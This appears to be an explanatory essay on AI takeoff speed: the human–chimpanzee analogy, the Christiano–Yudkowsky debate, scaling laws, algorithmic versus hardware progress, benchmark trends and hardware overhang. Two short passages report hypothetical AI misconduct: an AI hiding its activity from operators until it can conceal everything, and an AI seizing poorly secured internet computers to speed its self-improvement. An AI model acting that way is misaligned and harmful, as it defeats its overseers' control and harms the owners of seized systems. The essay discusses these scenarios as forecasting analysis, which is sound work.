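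Someone who starts out 25% confident in leaps should end up at most 40% confident if p is 50%, but could reach 77% if p is 10%. Yudkowsky answers that theories meant to explain away an awkward fact often have a low prior probability. That is a fair warning, but biologists have good independent reasons to think that selection lacks foresight and acts mostly on individuals. p also depends on whether simple changes were available, which is more doubtful.

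### Why do other animals have so little culture?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines that doubt in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He focuses on culture because an early form of culture is much easier to picture than an early form of science.

Ngo is 50% confident that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. In the comments he defines a simple change as one that moderate selection for early culture could produce in a fairly short period, perhaps 100,000 years. That is less than 2% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. At 25 years per generation, only four or five mutations with a 3% advantage could spread one after another in that time, although many independent ones could spread together.

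He then considers three explanations for why no other animal has culture as advanced as ours, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced culture is not very useful to animals with less than human general and social skills | 40% | Culture-like abilities could suddenly become valuable once other skills are good enough |
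| Selection does not directly favor advanced culture in such animals | 45% | Developers who do favor it could make gradual progress |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | Developers could add important skills quickly once an AI has the skills they depend on |

Lewis and Laland's work supports the idea that culture becomes useful abruptly, since a small drop in copying errors makes skills last much longer. Ngo also mentions Robin Dunbar's theory that human brains grew to handle larger social groups, in which culture may be more useful. A commenter objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house, so a species that gradually became better at copying might acquire the easy skills first. Its culture would then grow smoothly, even if each skill caught on suddenly. Ngo thought this a good point, but replied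 that accurate copying probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

Evolution may not have selected directly for cultural skills, because culture needs more than one participant. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener. Listeners also risk believing lies, and speakers may get nothing in return for useful information. But many animals have evolved altruism despite similar obstacles, often by helping relatives first, and Kevin Laland suggests that language also began among relatives. If chimpanzees could evolve altruism, it is puzzling that they did not evolve early culture, at least if culture would have helped them even more. Ngo still thinks a lack of direct selection is the most likely explanation, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

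Complexity is harder to assess. Human infants are very good at learning language, which may have required earlier selection for general mental skills. Nobody knows whether grammar needed complicated new brain mechanisms or mostly reflects existing ways of thinking.

Only the selection explanation clearly supports Christiano. The other two account for 55% of Ngo's estimate, and both could produce a jump even if someone had been selecting for culture from the start.

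### An oversight or a different goal?

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected in the comments to calling the absence of culture an evolutionary oversight. He imagines himself as a student trying to become a great physicist. After years of physics, he needs to understand tensors better, so he studies abstract algebra, which he learns unusually fast because of his practice with mathematics. His ability in algebra jumps while his ability in physics rises smoothly. It would be odd to say he had overlooked algebra until then, because he was trying to learn physics.

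Shah thinks natural selection was selecting for reproductive success, so it did not fail at producing intelligence. He would therefore expect continuous AI progress even if developers searched for improvements as badly as evolution does, provided they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He would find Ngo's case more believable if Ngo showed that developers were not selecting for intelligence.

Ngo replied that culture eventually helped humans reproduce, so we can say either that evolution wasn't optimizing for culture or that it was optimizing for reproduction and doing it badly. He considers the two descriptions roughly equivalent. Shah agreed that neither was false but thought the second was no use for prediction. He asked whether a monkey with a mutation that gave it a little early culture would have more children.

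If a mutation that gave a chimpanzee slightly more capacity for culture would not have led it to have more children, selection would not have favored the mutation, which supports Christiano's account of chimpanzees. But the reason might be that a little culture is useless for any purpose until other skills improve. In that case, developers who wanted useful AI would also see no benefit from early versions, and then a sudden gain. Shah's distinction between aims doesn't rule this out.

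Ngo proposed an experiment that would separate the two cases, though nobody could finish it in a reasonable time. Breeders would select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys built one. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as uneven as ours was. Shah expected it to be much more continuous, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence or culture.

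### Could developers miss something simple?

Ngo is more doubtful about the developers, and is only 30% confident that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach that modern AI is built on. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers can look at humans for ideas, but he points out that researchers have made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works.

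Christiano could answer that people in a field often overlook an important idea and later find it without causing a sharp jump. AI Impacts considers large jumps extremely rare across technologies and has found no convincing argument that they are more likely in AI, though it regards the question as open. Ngo thinks comparing AI with other technologies is misleading because people design most machines in detail, whereas training does most of the designing in modern AI.

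This makes the amount of available computing power important. Suppose an AI's ability equals the quality of its algorithm times its computing power, and one insight doubles the quality from 1 to 2. With 10 units of computing power, ability rises from 10 to 20. If nobody has the insight until there are 1,000 units, ability rises from 1,000 to 2,000, a gain a hundred times as large. But if insight and computing power simply add together, an insight worth 10 units raises ability only from 1,000 to 1,010. Ngo tentatively guesses that AI has moved towards the multiplying case, because researchers now use insights mainly to get more out of computing power.

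Developers also understand little of what happens inside neural networks, so they could easily miss an important general principle. Even if they know what they want, they may be unable to train for it, a problem Ngo calls "capabilities misspecification". OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, to predict text, hoping this would lead to broader skills. If developers train for what they can measure, an important ability that no measure includes could go undeveloped for years, much as culture did in chimpanzees.

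Christiano accepts that something like this can happen within a single training run, but he denies that it happens to the field as a whole, because different companies look for different abilities and customers complain about whatever is missing. Ngo himself mentions another reason for smooth progress. An animal has to do everything for itself, but an AI that lacks one skill can work with a person who has it. Partial abilities can therefore earn money long before an AI can do a whole job. This is a good reason to expect AI to become useful gradually while people and AI work together, but a weaker one once the remaining gain comes from not needing the person.

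On Ngo's figures, Christiano's reply has only a 15% chance of being entirely right if its two parts are independent. Ngo considers his two questions closely connected, however, and without independence the chance could be anywhere from zero to 30%. A commenter asked why he had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was evaluating a reply to a reply to one piece of evidence, and that at each level he became less sure that the argument was about the right thing. If Christiano's reply fails, the chimpanzee comparison regains its force as evidence for a fast takeoff, but it doesn't prove that there will be one.

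### A small change with wide effects

Yudkowsky granted part of the argument in his 2021 debate with Christiano. Because neither humans nor chimpanzees evolved under selection for generality, the ability to handle many unfamiliar kinds of problem, he expects the path to generality to look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it. He also finds it plausible that AI will first become general while it is still less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain.

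He objects that human evolution still shows what kinds of minds are possible. Selection for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other people produced brains that could eventually design nuclear plants, by adding relatively few genes to an ape. So there must be some design in which a small change gives a mind much wider abilities. AI developers might come across another such design, whatever they were aiming at.

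*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. That is good evidence against predicting ability from size alone, but Yudkowsky can explain it by saying that hominins crossed a threshold, and Christiano by saying that selection began to favor different skills.

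Yudkowsky reasonably complains that Christiano shows evolution's circumstances were different from AI's, then returns to smooth progress as the default without deriving a curve for AI progress. Christiano's argument gives us less reason to expect AI to repeat the human jump, but doesn't by itself show that AI progress will be gradual.

Christiano expects competition to make AI progress gradual. If a large sum would buy an AI that could take over the world, investors could have spent half as much six months earlier on one that was extremely profitable but couldn't take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks this assumes that everyone will know which approach will be profitable. Somebody might spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. The Wright brothers, for example, developed their aeroplane with a tiny part of the world's spending on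 transport.

They also disagree about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat leading Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky thinks it broke the trend in Go with relatively little new technology. Christiano attributes the jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expects such jumps to become harder as investment grows, because a newcomer would have to overtake an industry that had already spent enormous sums.

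### Continuous is not the same as slow

A quantity changes continuously if it passes through every value in between, however quickly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, but people might recognise the steady trend only afterwards.

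The same thing can happen to Christiano's own measure, world output. Suppose non-AI output stays at 1 unit, while AI output starts very small and multiplies by the same factor every year. The table shows the moment when total output begins its first one-year doubling.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output at that moment | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Christiano's label |
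|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 units | 2.9 times | Slow |
| 3 times | 1 unit | 1.98 times | On the boundary |
| 10 times | 0.125 units | 1.1 times | Fast |

A continuous takeoff can still count as a fast one. AI output grows steadily in all three rows, with no breakthrough. But with tenfold growth, AI is only a ninth of the economy when the one-year doubling begins, and total output has risen by about 12% in the previous four years.

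Even Christiano's slow takeoff is quick by other definitions. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Ngo suggests putting both Yudkowsky and Christiano in the fast camp and comparing them with Hanson, who expects AI to move the economy to a steeper exponential curve.

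Yudkowsky adds that an AI's effects can change abruptly even if its abilities improve gradually. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave, because they might still catch it. A small technical improvement might then let it hide everything, which would remove that reason and could change its behaviour completely.

### What each side predicted

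In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find predictions they could bet on. One topic was Codex, OpenAI's newly released program for writing code.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Income from Codex | Perhaps less than $10 million a year at first, then doubling every year | He would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two |
| AI's effect on AI research | AI doubles the speed of the whole field, then perhaps doubles it again after six months and again after three | AI that is mediocre at improving itself comes perhaps a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it |
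| World output before the most powerful AI | Very likely to grow by 10% in some year | No such year is necessary, and one caused by AI would look more like Christiano's forecast |
| Where the decisive system comes from | An industry that has already invested heavily in similar systems | Possibly an unusual prototype outside the main areas of investment |

Christiano and Yudkowsky ended the conversation without agreeing on a bet. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted extraordinary events at the end but nothing unusual beforehand, so he shouldn't claim that ordinary developments proved him right. The complaint is fair, but it also means that years of steady progress would be limited evidence for Christiano's view. They would fit his view better, but Yudkowsky's view allows them too.

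Yudkowsky and Soares were still using the comparison with chimpanzees in 2025, but Christiano's view seems to have changed. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently Christiano, later raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability is for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and the commenter put scenarios as sudden as the invention of teleportation below 10%. The commenter also estimated that AI's economic output was already growing more than threefold a year. If that rate continued until AI dominated the economy, the takeoff would be fast even if developers had found every useful improvement as early as Christiano expects.

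## Do gains in AI come from hardware or from algorithms, and are they sudden?

Researchers can train the same kind of AI program with more computing power, or change the program and keep the computing power fixed, and then compare test scores. They can't enlarge the brain of *Homo erectus* to run a similar test. AI therefore offers a direct check on the claim that large gains in intelligence need little extra hardware. The scores also give some idea of how sudden the gains are.

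### Scaling laws

Researchers usually measure hardware by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Training compute depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run.

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its error is large when it gave a low probability to what actually came next. Part of the error never goes away, because nobody could predict every word of a text. Scaling laws describe how the removable part falls as training compute grows:

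removable error = A / C<sup>α</sup>

Here C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate by training models of many sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found α to be 0.093 for a modern type of language model. At that value, halving the removable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute (2<sup>1/0.093</sup>). The table starts from an error of 1 and lowers it in equal steps.

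| Removable error | Training compute needed | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 times |
| 0.8 | 11 | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 46 | 4.2 times |
| 0.6 | 243 | 5.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1,725 | 7.1 times |

If progress is measured by prediction error, the view that equal gains need exponentially more compute is, if anything, an understatement, because each equal reduction in error requires multiplying compute by a larger factor than the last. The exact amount of compute needed is uncertain, though. A well-known earlier study, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into pieces, found an exponent of 0.154, which implies that halving the error would take only about 90 times the compute.

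Brain size multiplied by learning time may be about 6.6 times as large for humans as for chimpanzees. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.093, that increase would cut the removable error by only 16%. Brains may not follow such a law. If they do, either human brains also run much better algorithms than chimpanzee brains, or a modest fall in error can greatly increase what a mind can do.

### Why a smooth fall in error can bring abrupt gains

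Many tasks have several steps and fail if any step fails. If a task has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task 1% of the time. That rises to 12% if it gets each step right 90% of the time, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if the model made steadily fewer mistakes.

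Whole benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI, behave similarly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model one number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as the model's capability rises. It stays near zero while capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, passes 50% where the two are equal, and levels off near 100%. On one such curve, equal steps in capability raise the score from 2% to 12%, then to 50%, 88% and 98%.

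"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. For example, as a model grows, its score on addition jumps if it gets credit only when every digit is right, but rises smoothly if it gets credit for each correct digit.

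Their reply explains many of the jumps, but the jumps can still matter. An answer with most of the digits right is useless to a customer who needs the right total. Partial success could also be useless on a task that matters for takeoff, such as completing a research project without help.

### How fast training compute has grown

AI developers have scaled up hardware far more than hominin evolution did. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that training compute for the largest language models has grown five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The total increase is about 10,000-fold, or 13 doublings, compared with fewer than two doublings between chimpanzee and human brains.

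Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. The cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, so most of the growth comes from spending more money. Developers also train for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018 according to Epoch AI. Training times may soon stop growing, because training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense when a developer could wait and start with better chips and methods.

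The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that, if the trend continues until 2030, the largest models could use about 3,000 times as much training compute as they do now. Developers would be unlikely to spend so much if they knew of a cheap way to get the same gains from algorithms alone. But they would also buy more hardware if better algorithms made each chip more useful. Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation for why hominin brains grew.

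### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a model needs to match an earlier model's performance. If reaching a given score took 100 units of compute last year and takes 20 this year, efficiency has risen fivefold.

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. The most cited figure is threefold, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied models published between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues got sixfold from their combined benchmark scores. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher (2025) tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a range of scores. The median gain was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, and his overall guess was 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published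 estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold. At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found a 1.57-fold yearly gain.

The last column of this table shows what each figure would imply about hardware if ability rises by the same amount whenever the product of compute and efficiency doubles, and if training compute grows fivefold a year.

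| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | | 68% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 | 47% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 41% |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 times | 2–200 | 35% |

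Compute's estimated share of the gains ranges from a third to more than three-quarters. Ho and colleagues' own figures give a similar result. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year on their scale, and they estimate that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute. That is a little over half of the total gain, but their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units puts the share from algorithms anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

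Their figure is uncertain partly because it depends on how much extra compute improves a model. They estimated this from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share the same data and algorithms and differ mainly in compute. They then attributed any improvement that compute couldn't explain to algorithms, so the less extra compute appears to help, the larger the estimated contribution of algorithms. Efficiency rises fourfold a year according to the estimate from one family, fivefold from another and twentyfold from the third.

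Scher's figures are higher partly because he measured how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. Followers have an advantage because they know the goal is reachable and can train on text generated by that model. In an early example of this technique, called distillation, a small model kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. If we ignore the larger model's compute, this looks like a very large algorithmic gain.

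Scher's method can also go badly wrong when two similar models come out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million times in a year, which is implausible. A commenter on Scher's essay argued that the method is unreliable because single models can change its results so much. Scher replied that he doesn't trust the exact number either, but that nearly all reasonable variants of the method give a gain of more than three times a year.

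### Data as a third ingredient

A tenfold gain each year would compound to a factor of a million over the six years between GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could explain such a gain, because the two designs have so much in common. It suggests two explanations: better data, and a few algorithms whose benefits grow with scale.

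*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the gains credited to better algorithms came from better data. Developers trained early language models on largely unselected web text, but trained later ones on carefully filtered text, much of it written for training by people or other models.

Patel and Han tested this by combining each year's methods with each year's data. At their largest scale, replacing 2019 data with 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the 2019 model design with the 2025 one helped only as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Changing both was equivalent to using about 15 times the compute, far less than the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, and they tested them on fairly easy questions. They also warn that data quality may matter less for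 large models, and that the main benefit of new designs was to make very large training runs possible.

Whether a gain comes from data or from a new design matters for the comparison with human evolution, because better data resembles better teaching more than a better brain design. If most "algorithmic" progress is progress in data, AI's recent history fits the cultural account of the human jump better than Yudkowsky's view that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in their brains' algorithms. The resemblance is loose, because developers choose training data deliberately and nobody did the same for what early humans learned.

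### Algorithms that need hardware

Gundlach and colleagues tested the other explanation by removing recent improvements from a small modern model, one at a time and then together. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute, and all of them combined had saved less than 90%, a gain of less than 10-fold. That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported for 2012 to 2023.

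They then compared two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, at several scales. The LSTM, the standard choice before 2017, reads a text one piece at a time. The transformer, which nearly all large language models now use, can compare all the pieces of a text with one another at once. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high level of error, and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower level. Its advantage widened because its error fell faster as compute grew.

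Extended to the largest models of 2023, this trend gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, all the improvements studied give a 3,360-fold advantage. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, the transformer and the better rule account for 88% of the total.

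The same algorithms had the same effect as using thousands of times more compute in a large training run, but perhaps only 20 times more in a very small one. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from algorithms, because most of the algorithmic gain would not have appeared without the hardware. The answer also depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. If a developer keeps using the same transformer design with more and more compute, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

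This goes further than Ngo's suggestion that insights now multiply the effect of computing power. In his example a good insight doubles ability at any scale, whereas here the multiplier grows with scale. The finding also gives some support to Yudkowsky's remark that a better algorithm would have been worth much less to hominins with spider-sized brains. The human jump may have come from a change in wiring that made little difference until brains were large. Gundlach and colleagues warn that AI developers could similarly overlook an important improvement because it does nothing useful in small tests.

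The 88% is an extrapolation. The study's transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, while commercial models have many billions, and Epoch AI points out that the calculation extends the trend over about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would therefore change the result a great deal. The study also leaves out the methods that have driven much of the progress since 2024. The best models have improved a lot in that time with little growth in training compute, so gains that depend on growing compute can't easily explain the improvement.

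### More ability without more training compute

The clearest example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT had been about a hundred times as large as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still much better, scoring 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale.

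GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. The fivefold yearly growth describes the largest training runs, which didn't always produce the best models. One of the leading models, OpenAI's o3, scores 147 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. This is the closest AI has come to the hominin case, because ability rose a lot while hardware increased no more than it did between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's.

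The main reason was a change in how developers train models. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training) and is then trained further to make it useful (post-training). Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason at length before answering, largely by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that this let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind.

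But the compute of the final training run is only part of the hardware behind a model. GPT-5 may have drawn on at least three other sources:

- *Experiments.* Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Its projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.
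- *Other models.* A larger model can write training material for a smaller one. It isn't public how far OpenAI did this for GPT-5.
- *Use.* A model that reasons at length does more computing for every answer, so some of the cost moves from training to use.

GPT-5 therefore shows that a model can become much more capable without a larger final training run, but not that the whole effort needed little hardware. Brain size is a similarly incomplete measure, because it reflects only the finished brain and not the millions of animals that lived and died while that brain evolved.

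Gains of this kind are also hard to repeat. Post-training could grow very quickly because it began as a small share of training compute. Once it makes up a large share, tripling it nearly triples the total compute needed. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index

If AI were repeating the hominin jump as a sudden event, the index should show a step. These are some of the models that set a record when they came out, with scores from Epoch AI:

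| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line by about 14 points a year. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by about six points a year, so progress became more than twice as fast and then stayed at the new speed.

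The closest thing to a sudden jump was o1-mini, which scored 6.6 points above the previous record. By AI Impacts' measure, this equaled about one year of earlier progress, compared with about five for the 2007 jump in computer chess. One year may be an overestimate, because the likely range for o1-mini's score goes as low as 133.

The date of the change is also unclear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Ho and colleagues found almost the same thing, but when they tested their method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. The speed-up is probably real, since another measure shows something similar, but the data aren't enough to attribute it to one invention.

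The index has no natural unit, so a straight line on it doesn't mean that the practical effects of AI grow at a steady pace. Ho and colleagues found that equal steps on their version of the index roughly correspond to equal multiplications of the length of task a model can complete, so a straight line on it corresponds to roughly exponential growth in task length.

### Longer and longer tasks

The measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model fails half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months over the longer record, and Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. Like the index, time horizons show faster growth but no obvious jump.

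By 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It can't distinguish a 20-hour time horizon from a 200-hour one. Time horizons are therefore good evidence against a jump before 2026 but poor evidence about progress since then, because a sudden gain beyond 16 hours could go unnoticed.

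### A jump on one benchmark

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose abruptly in 2026. The benchmark consists of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March, the best AI score was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, on the setup the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms.

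In about six months, AI went from solving almost nothing on this benchmark to solving much of what people can solve, with scores rising from 0.5% to 62.7%. The S-shaped curve could explain this rise without AI having crossed a threshold like the one Yudkowsky suspects in hominins, though someone who followed only this benchmark might conclude that it had. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155, Opus 5 scores 161.6, and GPT-6 Astra scores about 167, according to Epoch AI's page on it. That 12-point rise is less than a year of progress at the usual rate, but a steep enough S-curve would turn it into the rise seen on the benchmark.

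A single S-curve doesn't fit perfectly. It would multiply the odds of success by the same factor for each point on the index, but the odds nearly doubled per point between the two Claude models and rose by less than 30% per point between Opus 5 and Astra. Around the middle of 2026, the models may have gained an ability that helps with unfamiliar puzzles but that the index hardly measures. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles once the benchmark was public. Because the index averages many tests, it could stay smooth while one important ability jumped.

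One detail of Astra's result does separate algorithms from training compute. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% in a second setup, which adds features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has available as it works. The trained model was the same, so the additional 37 percentage points came from the software around it, perhaps with more computing while it played.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% can't be divided this way because developers don't publish how much compute went into pre-training, post-training and experiments for their leading models, or how much each model used while solving the puzzles. In July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. Public figures for post-training compute are so scarce that no one has a reliable growth rate for it, even though much of the progress since 2024 seems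 to have come from post-training. Outsiders can't tell from the scores whether Astra used ten times the compute of Claude Opus 4.6 or hardly any more.

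## Can AI take off on hardware that already exists?

An AI might be able to improve without new hardware if there is a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing hardware that a better algorithm could use immediately. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued that the overhang was already large in 2008. He wrote that computing was so far ahead of AI theory that we had "incredibly fast computers we don't know how to use for thinking". He expected that getting AI right could cause a sudden jump in capability.

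Yudkowsky's argument rests partly on serial speed, the number of steps a machine can take one after another each second. A processor of the time could take about two billion, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. The brain must therefore do anything that takes a second in about a hundred consecutive steps, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity only looks up stored answers. If so, a medium-sized cluster of computers with a well-designed program could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power. A commenter objected that the brain's parallel activity is real computation, like that of a graphics chip. In that case, serial speed can't replace it, and total computing power is the better comparison.

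An AI could also exploit a hardware overhang by spreading to more computers. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly secured computers on the internet, or rents more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at finding improvements, the work would take five years instead of fifty.

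### How many brains fit in a data centre?

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the best-known estimates of the brain's capacity. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and compared four methods of estimating how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) are enough to match a brain's abilities. One method, which adds up the signals between neurons and the changes involved in learning, gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> is less than 10%.

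Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision commonly used in AI. In 2024 the company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, which together perform about 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, and developers have built larger data centres since. The table shows how many brains the xAI data centre would equal.

| Capacity of one brain (FLOP/s) | Brains equal to 100,000 H100 chips |
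|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 million |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 100,000 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.1 |

These are peak speeds, and real programs often reach less than half of them. Even so, existing hardware could run a great many human-level minds with software as good as the brain's, unless the brain's capacity is near the top of Carlsmith's range.

Training could also become more efficient. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in its first 20 years. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by the usual estimate, about 30 times as many. The comparison makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because a baby starts with a design that evolution improved over hundreds of millions of years. But once developers have a design that good, they don't have to repeat the search for it.

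One objection is that the brain's algorithms may already be close to the best possible for its hardware. Critics reply that a rat's brain would look just as close to optimal by measures such as energy use, yet human brains can do far more. Even if the objection is right, it only limits how far AI could exceed the brain's efficiency, and matching that efficiency would be enough to create a large overhang.

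### A brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a scenario common in older discussions, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using "very little compute". He thinks something like this could still happen, and expects it to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain, rather than from larger language models. The brain shows that some algorithm can learn language, science and engineering from one lifetime of experience, on hardware that a few chips might match. Byrnes has estimated that getting from an early version of such an AI to superintelligence would take about 30 person-years of work, which a team of 30 could do in a year.

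One objection is that if a much better kind of AI existed, somebody would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which became popular in 2025 and has its thickest part closer to the hands. They show that people can miss a simple idea for a long time, but nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases, as companies are on AI.

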